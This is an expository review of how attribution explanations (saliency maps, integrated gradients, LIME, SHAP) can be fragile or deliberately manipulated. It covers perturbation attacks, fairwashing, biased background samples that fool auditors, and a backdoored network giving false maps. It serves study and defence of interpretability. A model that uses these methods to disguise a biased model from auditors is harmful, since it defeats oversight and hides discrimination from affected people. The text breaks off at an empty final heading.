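# Fragility and adversarial manipulation of attribution explanations

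## What attribution explanations are and where they can be manipulated

An attribution explanation is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that is supposed to show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. The features may be the entries on a loan form, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph. People use attributions when a model is too complex for them to work out its reasoning from its parameters. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) call attributions the most explored class of explanation in machine learning in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than fifty papers.

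Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank sends the applicant the features that an attribution method scored highest: low income, high existing debt and a short time in her present job. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) uses a similar case to describe what people hope for from such a list, which is that the bank can show the decision did not rest on illegal or unethical grounds and the customer gets some feedback. But if the model in fact relied mainly on her sex, the list is false. The method may simply be a poor one, or somebody may have changed the reasons without changing the refusal, by altering her application, the model, the data that the method uses for comparison, or the selection of what she sees. This report is about that kind of manipulation.

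Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a formal definition. For a model F and an input x with n features, an attribution relative to a baseline x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x). The baseline represents the absence of a cause, because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image networks, the baseline is usually a black image. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and each method interprets it differently. There is also no independent record of the true contributions to check an attribution against. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test of attribution methods but found none that could distinguish faults in the method, faults in the model and artefacts of the altered test data.

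### Four ways to compute the scores

The gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score S that a network gives to a class, and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel of the image I₀:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A saliency map shows the size of each entry of w as a heatmap over the image. Bright pixels are those where a small change moves the score most. The method needs only one backward pass, and researchers use it to quickly see which parts of an image a classifier is sensitive to.

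A gradient is a slope at one point, though, and a slope can be zero where the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

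$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The integral is ½, so multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness makes the method suitable for deep networks whose output is a quantity to divide among the inputs, such as an insurance premium.

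Both of these need access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME for models that one can only query. LIME makes many altered copies z of the input x, collects the model's answer f(z) to each, and fits a simple linear model g to the answers, with more weight on copies close to x:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

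Here z′ is the copy in a readable form (for example, a list of the words it keeps from a text), D is a distance, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises explanations with too many features. The coefficients of g are the attribution. LIME works on any classifier and requires no knowledge of its design.

SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who jointly produce the prediction, and pay each one its Shapley value:

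$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, and f_S(x) is the model's average output given only the features in S. The formula adds feature i to every possible group of other features and averages the resulting changes in output. SHAP also works on any model, and people use it mainly on tabular data like the records that banks and courts keep.

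A trained model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from reference examples, called the background data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the background average. Suppose a credit model adds 0.1 points for every thousand of income, and an applicant earns 30 thousand. If people in the background data earn 40 thousand on average, her income scores −1.0 and counts as a reason for refusal. If they average 25 thousand, it scores +0.5 and counts in her favour, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both scores are correct, but the first explains why she did worse than one group, and the second why she did better than another.

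### The data manifold

The data manifold is the small region of input space in which real data lie. If each combination of values that somebody could type into the loan form is a point in a room, the manifold is like a large sheet of paper hanging there, and real applicants are dots on the sheet. A point away from the sheet is off-manifold, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Training fits the model to the dots and leaves its behaviour in the rest of the room largely unconstrained. The imbalance is greater than this picture suggests, because a sheet has two dimensions and a room only three. An image has as many dimensions as it has pixel values, and Anders and colleagues assume, as is common in machine learning, that natural images lie on a surface with far fewer.

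All four methods depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. A gradient includes the model's slope in directions that lead away from that data. Integrated gradients follow a line from a black image to a photograph, through artificial images in between. LIME and SHAP query the model on copies whose values have been mixed or altered, regardless of whether such a person could exist. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) compared LIME-style copies with real records from the COMPAS data, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Even when everything was reduced to two dimensions, a crude projection, the copies formed a visibly different pattern from the real defendants. An attribution for a real person therefore depends in part on how the model treats unrealistic inputs, and monitoring only its real decisions won't reveal that behavior.

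### Four points at which the reasons can change

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker changes: the data, the model, or the explanation itself. They write f for the model and g(f, x) for the explanation of its prediction on x. For this report, "data" needs to be split in two, because different parties usually control the input being explained and the data that the explainer uses for comparison.

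| What changes | Who can change it | Access needed | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, x → x′ | The user who submits it, a third party who handles it on the way, or the provider | The input, plus the model's gradients or at least its answers | Whoever acts on the explanation, often the provider's own staff |
| The model, f → f′ | The provider, or a contractor who trains the model | Training or the finished weights | Customers, auditors, regulators |
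| The explainer's data, X → X′ | The provider, or anyone who can edit the stored data | The sample that the explainer draws on | The auditor, including one who computes the scores personally |
| The choice of what to show, g → g′ | The provider | Nothing beyond its own model and tools | Whoever sees only the chosen explanation |

The provider may be the victim only when the manipulation changes the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a doctor who uses a saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. Someone who could alter the image invisibly could move the bright region elsewhere while the diagnosis stayed "malignant". Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if the image can be changed so that it looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different explanation. The change need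 not be deliberate, and they mention measurement bias as another possible source.

When the model itself is manipulated, the attacker can be its provider. Slack and colleagues consider a provider that wants to deploy a biased classifier for bail, parole or credit decisions but must let customers and regulators query it. This provider has a strong incentive to build a model that discriminates against real applicants but produces innocuous attributions. Anders and colleagues prove that, for gradients and some other attribution methods, such a model always exists in principle if the data lie on a manifold of low enough dimension. In their example, a bank needs only a redundant feature for tax paid to build one. A contractor can also manipulate a model without the provider's knowledge. Baniecki and Biecek describe a network with a backdoor that produces a false attribution map only when a particular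 sticker appears in the image.

An explanation can be manipulated through the data given to the explainer, without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an auditor who has already seen from a model's outputs that it favours one group. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features correlated with group membership. To test this claim, the auditor wants to compute SHAP values, which requires real records. The company can plausibly cite privacy as a reason to share only a sample, which it chooses itself. The auditor then runs the standard software himself on the true model and gets exactly the scores the company wanted. Sampling alone would not arouse suspicion, because the SHAP library itself draws 100 examples at random when the background data set is larger than that.

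Choosing which explanation to show is the form of manipulation that takes the least skill. The provider picks the method, the baseline and the width of LIME's neighbourhood, and these choices can change the result. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, so a provider can show whichever one suits it. The provider can also replace the model in the explanation with a readable substitute that looks fairer than the original. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) treats this as a form of fairwashing, which means using a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair.

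Research has not concentrated on the attacks that a provider is best placed to carry out. The survey's main table of attacks lists 25 works. Thirteen change only data, and nine of those do it through the input under explanation. Six change the model, three change model and data together, and one changes the explanation. The remaining two use explanations to breach privacy and manipulate nothing. These proportions are nearly the reverse of the risks to the refused applicant, because the bank has a motive to mislead her and controls everything except, perhaps, what she wrote on the form.

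Whether a deception succeeds also depends on what its target can see. Vadillo (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, studies cases in which a person looks at the input, the classification and the explanation together, and argues that the attacker's strategy must fit the type of problem and the person's expertise. A radiologist may notice that a heatmap highlights the corner of a scan, while a loan applicant who is given "income" as the explanation has nothing to check it against.

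### What does not count as manipulation

An attribution method can be inaccurate without any manipulation, as the gradient is for the flat function above. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME may be unable to give a faithful explanation where a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in how LIME explanations are fitted. Unlike these errors, those in a manipulated attribution are chosen to serve someone's interests, and the attribution may already have been tested against the likely checks. Laberge and colleagues describe a company that runs the auditor's own statistical tests on a sample before handing it over. A single false list looks the same whether the error is honest or deliberate, so a dishonest provider can blame the method.

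An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. In the survey's notation, f(x) ≠ f(x′), whereas an attack on the explanation keeps f(x) ≈ f(x′) and changes the explanation g. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that attacks on explanations may be especially hard to detect because the labels stay the same. Most monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, so it would miss these attacks.

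An unfair model can also have a true explanation. Anders and colleagues construct a credit model with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, both scaled to similar size. Its gradient is those two weights, so the attribution exposes the discrimination. Laberge and colleagues describe a case that is harder to interpret, in which a model never uses the protected feature (an attribute, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts) but uses others that correlate with it. The protected feature's attribution is correctly zero, but the two groups still fare very differently. A reader who took that zero as proof of equal treatment would have misunderstood what attributions measure, even though nobody had manipulated the explanation. An outcome test, which compares decisions between groups, would reveal the gap.

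### Measuring how far an attribution has moved

Experiments need a number for "substantially different". Ghorbani and colleagues use two. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are still among the k highest afterwards. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings: with dᵢ for the number of places that feature i has moved and n for the number of features, it equals

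$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, −1 a complete reversal.

Neither number takes account of where a pixel lies. For saliency maps there is also structural similarity, or SSIM, a standard measure from image processing. It slides a small window over two images p and q and compares their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σ_pq in each position:

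$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q)=\frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q+c_1)(2\sigma_{pq}+c_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2)}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ only prevent division by numbers near zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps and falls as their patterns diverge. Whether low or high similarity means a successful attack depends on the attacker's aim. Ghorbani and colleagues mostly try to move the map as far as possible from the original, so they want low similarity to it. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) steer the map towards a target they chose, so success means high similarity to that target.

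All three measures treat features as interchangeable, although an auditor cares more about some features than others. Suppose a model uses twenty features, and sex drops from first place to fourth while the three features behind it each move up one. The squared moves add up to 12, so the rank correlation is 0.99, and two of the original top three features are still there. The explanation has hardly changed by either measure, but an applicant who receives the top three reasons no longer sees sex, which would have led her to consult a lawyer. For tables of personal data, Slack and colleagues therefore use a more direct measure, the percentage of people for whom the protected feature is among the three highest scores.

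## Small input changes that alter a saliency map but not the prediction

To measure how fragile saliency maps are, Ghorbani and colleagues turned their definition of fragility into an optimisation problem. Write a(x) for the attribution of an image x, and δ for a change to that image. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\bigl(a(x),\,a(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{label}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{label}(x)$$

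where D measures how different the two attributions are. The bound ε applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may touch the whole picture but may not change any one pixel by much. At ε = 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no pixel moves by more than about 3% of its range. The scores in each map are first divided by their total, so an attack can't succeed just by making the whole map brighter or dimmer.

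The choice of D depends on the attacker's aim, and Ghorbani and colleagues tried three. A top-k attack lowers the combined share of the scores held by the k pixels that scored highest in the original map. A mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores) as far as possible from its original position. A targeted attack raises the share of the scores inside a region the attacker chose beforehand. In one of their examples, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and after a targeted attack the heatmap highlights a cloud above the truck while the label stays the same.

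All three attacks work in small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates which tiny change to each pixel would increase D fastest and makes that change. At the end, the attacker keeps the most successful image that still has its original label. The calculation needs the derivative of the attribution, which for a gradient map is already a derivative of the network's score. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. The network's gradient therefore stays constant over small regions of input space and jumps at their borders. Inside a region, the calculation gives zero in every direction, so it can't guide the attacker even if a large jump is very close.

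The way round this is to replace ReLU during the search with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

For large β the curve almost coincides with ReLU, but its slope changes gradually, so the attacker can tell how to change the image. The attacker needs the substitute only for the search, because the resulting images also fool the attribution of the original ReLU network.

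### How far the maps moved

Ghorbani and colleagues ran these attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that a pre-trained network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the network in proportion to how far each neuron's activity differs from its activity on a reference image. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. The top-k and mass-centre attacks both lowered the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation far more than random noise did. Integrated gradients were the hardest to change by every measure, but they still changed. Maps for CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller, were harder to alter than those for ImageNet images.

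As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from every pixel. For all three methods, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. However, they report in the appendix that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged and that only local pockets of the scores were sensitive, so the low overlap does not mean that a little camera noise would wipe out a heatmap.

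Two saliency maps can highlight the same object yet share few of their top 1,000 pixels, because 1,000 pixels are a small part of a photograph. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has 50,176 of them, so the top 1,000 are the top 2%. Suppose a dog's head covers 5,000 pixels with nearly equal scores. Tiny differences then decide which fifth of the head makes the top 1,000, and a second random selection from the same head would share only about 200 pixels with the first. The overlap would be 20%, although the heatmap still covers only the head. If the top pixels were scattered at random over the whole picture, the overlap would be about 2%.

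How much this exaggeration matters depends on whether individual features have distinct meanings. Two neighbouring pixels on the dog's ear show the same thing, so it does no harm if they swap places in the ranking, but a swap between income and sex on a loan form matters. For photographs, the movement of the centre of mass is a better guide, because Ghorbani and colleagues found that it matched people's impression of change more closely than overlap or rank correlation did. Their mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes, even though the top-k attack did about as well on the other two measures. I would therefore base the case for fragility in images on the deliberate attacks, which move the bright region to another part of the picture, and much less on the 30% figure.

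Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment with influence functions, which identify the training examples that mattered most for a prediction, fits this reading. They attacked these explanations on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. With ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average, and the old and new rankings were essentially unrelated. Random noise of a similar size lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

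### Making the map copy a chosen picture

An attacker who merely scatters the scores may end up with a map that looks broken, which could make its reader suspicious. Dombrowski and colleagues instead choose a target map t in advance and look for an altered image x̃ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde x)=\lVert a(\tilde x)-t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f(\tilde x)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the new attribution and the target. The second is the squared change in the network's output, weighted by γ. Since f(x) contains the probabilities of all the classes, the attacker has to preserve the network's confidence as well as its predicted label, which is stricter than Ghorbani's condition. The formula does not limit how far x̃ may move from x, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the images afterwards and found them very similar.

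They tested six attribution methods. Three use the gradient fairly directly: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The other three send the score backwards through the network using different rules. Guided backpropagation drops negative values, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it, and pattern attribution multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from the data. They ran each method 100 times on VGG-16, a widely used image network. Each run used two random ImageNet photographs, one to supply the target map and one to alter.

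Every altered photograph kept its classification, and the median change in the output was about one thousandth for all six methods. In one run, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The attack gave similar results on three other networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and also worked on CIFAR-10, so the result is unlikely to be due to one badly designed method or one unusual network.

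Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the attribution method is not at fault. A gradient describes the network's sensitivity at one particular input, and the attack changes that input. The gradient is correct at both inputs, and the maps differ because the network responds differently at each. This helps an engineer, because it directs attention to the network's curvature and to smoothing as a possible remedy. It is less help to a doctor planning a biopsy, because the two maps still highlight different places. The defence also seems weaker for methods meant to divide up the output, such as integrated gradients. If the picture and the output have barely changed, it is difficult to accept that the contributions have moved from the truck to the cloud, even if the arithmetic is right in both cases.

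### A constant shift, with no search at all

These attacks use the network's gradients to find a suitable perturbation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, got misleading attributions with simple arithmetic. They add the same fixed vector m to every input, and then adjust the bias b of each neuron in the first layer to cancel it:

$$w^\top(x+m)+\bigl(b-w^\top m\bigr)=w^\top x+b$$

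Every layer after the first receives the same numbers as before, so the new network's predictions on the shifted images always match the old network's predictions on the original ones. The basic test used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and set m to −1 for every pixel, so brightness values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. A similar difference might arise if two hospitals stored their scans in different formats. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

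A neuron that computes wx + b outputs 1 when w = 2, x = 0.5 and b = 0. If x shifts to −0.5 and b changes to 2, the output is still 1 and the gradient with respect to x is still 2. But the gradient multiplied by the input changes from +1 to −1, so a feature that was attributed as supporting the prediction is now attributed as opposing it.

The experiment on the digits gave the same pattern. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients produced identical maps when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was all zeros. Zero meant black in the original encoding but means white in the shifted one, so the method compares the shifted digit with a white image instead of the intended black one.

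A black baseline does not solve the problem in general, because m can differ between pixels. Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the shift, and a checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. They then drew a cat by hand and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input equal to the drawing for a chosen digit, keeping the shift weak enough that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the map from every attribution method in that test except pattern attribution, which uses the data's covariance to correct for the shift.

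This is not strictly an input manipulation, because it also changes the model's biases, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out. The provider could do it, deliberately or by accident, because it controls both the model and how files are prepared for it, but a patient or hacker who can only alter the image could not. Normalising the data before computing attributions would undo these shifts for many methods, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations would survive it. They also note that anyone looking at the map would notice a cat on a handwritten digit. Such a check may not be available for sound or text.

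### Newer networks and other kinds of data

SqueezeNet, VGG-16 and the MNIST network are old and small by present standards. Many image models are now transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let the representation of each patch draw on the others through a mechanism called attention. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, compared a transformer, ViT-B16, with the older convolutional network ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Their attack needs less access than the earlier ones. It uses only the predictions and explanations that the system returns, and in a single step it mixes in faint pixels from a picture of the class that the model considers second most likely. They report the total change in the scores as a percentage of the original map's total, alongside a baseline of random noise. These are the figures for one of the milder settings:

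| Attribution method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images to approximate Shapley values. In all four attacks, confidence in the predicted class changed by 2.5% or less on average. The attack is clearly stronger than noise on the transformer, ViT-B16, but only slightly stronger on ResNet-18, where noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did when Pesce and colleagues altered very few pixels. Their claim that the attack significantly outperforms noise therefore holds much better for ViT-B16. The percentage has the same weakness as the top-1,000 overlap, because it adds up changes pixel by pixel and ignores whether the bright region has moved.

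*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods across convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer, without an attacker. Stability depended on the combination of method and network, so I would not conclude that transformers have more fragile explanations in general. Grad-CAM++, which draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, had an instability score (lower is better) of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On another transformer, Swin-B, it was about as stable as its simpler predecessor, Grad-CAM. VarGrad, another method, scored 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on a third transformer. A few extreme images produced much of these high averages, which come from a single random seed, so I would not put much weight on their exact size. Attention Rollout had one of the most stable results, 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat,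 which left little to change when the input did.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text. The heatmap in their main test scores each image patch by how closely it resembles a given word, which is a looser measure than how much the patch contributed to the output. Their changes to the image shifted the predicted probabilities by at most 0.004 on average. To compare the heatmaps before and after the attack, they divided the number of top patches common to both maps by the number in either. That ratio was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed in the top set. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the ratio was 0.73 to 0.87, and roughly 84% to 93% stayed.

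These numbers don't support Babadi and Karimipour's conclusion that an attacker can change the explanations arbitrarily. The conclusion is also doubtful because, when they tested the separate parts of their attack, the heatmap changed most in the version without the term for changing the explanation, which is the opposite of what they wrote. When they tried images made for one CLIP model on another, the maps still changed, though usually less, so an attacker without access to the target model might partly succeed by using a similar public one.

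Recent work in medical imaging looks at ordinary disturbances more than at attacks. *CAMEO* (2026) computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for 3,000 photographs of skin conditions and recomputed them after adding slight random noise. The mean structural similarity between the original and recomputed maps was 0.758, and 744 of the images (24.8%) fell below 0.7, the study's threshold for an unstable explanation. Separately, in about half of the images, more than 40% of the map's total score lay along the border of the picture, where the lesion usually is not. Such a map may be stable and still be useless to a dermatologist. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tests stability under six everyday changes, such as brighter light, blur and JPEG compression. It treats a good score as evidence of robustness to those changes only, not of a correct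 diagnosis or a correctly located lesion.

Changes in text explanations are also hard to measure. An attacker who wants to preserve the meaning of a review will replace words with synonyms. Suppose the attacker changes "film", the most important word in the original explanation, to "movie", which then ranks first in the new one. A standard overlap measure counts the top feature as lost, although a reader would learn the same thing from both explanations. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, argues that studies of text explanations have overestimated the success of attacks for this reason, and proposes giving partial credit based on how close the words are in meaning. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) likewise finds some of the usual measures too sensitive to support conclusions about robustness, and matches each original word with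 its replacement before comparing the explanations.

For audio, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked three detectors of AI-generated songs. Using 100 recordings, they tried to move the Grad-CAM and LRP heatmaps, which show the times and frequencies that a detector supposedly relied on. A limit on the size of the change, like the ε for pixels, is a poor guide to what people hear, so their attack uses masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones near it. It penalises only the part of the added noise that is too loud to be hidden. On PESQ, a computed scale of sound quality that goes up to 4.5, the altered recordings had median scores of 3.77 to 4.43. An attack without this penalty scored about 2.8 and left artefacts that a listener would easily hear.

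Kitłowski and colleagues report less about how far the heatmaps moved. They combine the change in the map with sound quality into one score, set it to zero if the detector's prediction changes, and then rank the nine pairings of detector and attack. A low rank means the explanation is easy to manipulate. The mean rank was 3.00 for AST, a transformer, 4.17 for the convolutional VGGish, and 7.83 for SpecTTTra. Because ranks give only the order, AST's maps could have moved a great deal more than the others or only somewhat more. The researchers conclude, partly from a separate analysis of the direction of the map shifts, that attention-based detectors are easier to steer than convolutional ones. However, SpecTTTra also uses attention, and its explanations were the hardest of the three to manipulate.

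Dense rock and electronic tracks tended to be the easiest to attack, because they have plenty of sound to mask the added noise. Classical and acoustic pieces with frequent silences were the hardest.

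## Why attributions change so easily: curvature and high dimension

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score x₁ for income and a score x₂ for savings, and takes the larger as the overall score, g = max(x₁, x₂). Anna has 1.00 for income and 0.99 for savings, and Ben has 0.99 and 1.00, so both get an overall score of 1.00. A tiny rise in Anna's income score would raise her overall score, but a tiny rise in her savings score would not, so her gradient is (1, 0). Ben's is (0, 1). The two applicants are almost identical and get the same result, but the gradient attributes Anna's result entirely to income and Ben's entirely to savings. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero do the same, because income is the larger score all along the line from (0, 0) to Anna, and savings is the larger all along the line to Ben.

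A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The kink lies where income equals savings, and Anna and Ben are on opposite sides of it. Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 1 changes the gradients to about (0.5025, 0.4975) for Anna and the reverse for Ben. At β = 100, softplus bends much more sharply, and the gradients are about (0.73, 0.27) for Anna and the reverse for Ben.

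Smoothing has drawbacks even in this example. At β = 1 it raises both applicants' overall score from 1.00 to about 1.69, so the new gradients belong to a different function from the one the bank uses. Income also still ranks first for Anna and savings for Ben, so letters that name only the top reason would differ as much as before.

### The Hessian and the number of features

For a smooth model with score S(x), Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient after a small perturbation δ:

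$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The entries of the matrix H, called the Hessian, measure how fast the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. A linear model S = w·x has a Hessian of zero, so changing the input cannot alter its gradient w.

To see why the number of features matters, take the simplest nonlinear model, S = q(w·x), where q is a curve such as the logistic function. The gradient score of every feature then changes by the same relative amount:

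$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\;q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}$$

An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε maximizes w·δ by raising every feature with a positive weight and lowering every feature with a negative one, which makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the length of w stays about the same however many features there are. If w has length 1 and its n weights are equal, each weight is 1/√n and they add up to √n. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, w·δ is therefore 224ε. With random changes of +ε or −ε, most of the effects cancel, and w·δ is typically about ε for any number of pixels. This explains why attacks change the maps so much more than noise of the same size.

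However, this simple model's map is not fragile. All its scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the map stays the same once they are divided by their total, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. The map can change only if the network has at least two hidden units with different weights. The gradient is then a mixture of their weight vectors, and a coordinated perturbation can increase one unit's share of the mixture and reduce another's, as happens between Anna and Ben. The dimension argument applies to the input of each unit, so it probably also holds for deep networks, but the calculation does not prove this. The small CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than the ImageNet images, which fits the argument, but the two sets went through different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

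In a ReLU network, the Hessian of a class score is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would predict no change at all between Anna and Ben. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) examines whether networks made of straight pieces have regions of high curvature. The answer depends on which output one explains. The training loss is curved even in these networks because it uses softmax, a curved function that turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, this curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. For confident predictions, the kinks where the straight pieces meet are therefore the more likely cause of a large change in the map.

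### The curvature theorem

On a hiking map, a contour line joins points at the same height, and the steepest way up is at right angles to it. Similarly, the inputs to which a network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along the surface, so the gradient can change direction only where the surface bends. The contour through Anna and Ben has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). Anna is 0.01 below the corner and Ben is 0.01 to its left, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

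Dombrowski and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem about networks with softplus units. Let h(x) be the gradient divided by its length, let d(p, p₀) be the length of the shortest path between two inputs along the surface, and let λ_max be the largest curvature of the surface nearby. Then

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Curvature is how much the perpendicular turns per unit of distance, so the total turn cannot exceed the largest curvature times the distance, which gives the first inequality. The second inequality holds because the second derivative of softplus contains a factor β, which limits the Hessian to β times a constant built from the network's weights. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives a limit on the curvature. In the smoothed version of the bank's score, the largest curvature is about 0.71β. At β = 1 and a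 distance of about 0.014, the normalised gradients can differ by at most 0.01, and Anna's and Ben's differ by almost exactly that. With ReLU they differ by 1.41.

The theorem assumes that the surface is in one piece within the neighbourhood and that the gradient's length never falls below some positive number c. Because C contains 1/c, the bound is of little use where the output is nearly flat. C also contains products of the norms of the weight matrices, so it can be enormous in a deep network. Sixteen layers whose weight matrices have norm 2 contribute a factor of 65,536. Ghorbani and colleagues admit that their similar bound would rarely be tight. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for the ReLU networks that both groups attacked.

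A small change to the pixels does not guarantee a small bound either, because the bound depends on distance measured along the surface. Two images that look alike can be far apart along the surface if it curves between them.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it proves that low curvature is enough to keep gradients stable, but not that high curvature caused the attacks to succeed, although the paper's title attributes them to geometry. The evidence for that cause comes from experiments in which Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the explanation and the maps became harder to manipulate. The same group's *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes penalising the Hessian during training.

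The proof covers only the plain gradient, though Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods such as LRP because smoothing helped there too. It also limits how far the scores move but doesn't guarantee that they keep their order. Anna's smoothed scores are only 0.005 apart, so a very small movement can swap them. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore proposes widening the gaps between the scores directly, without regard to curvature.

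### Why the prediction can stay the same

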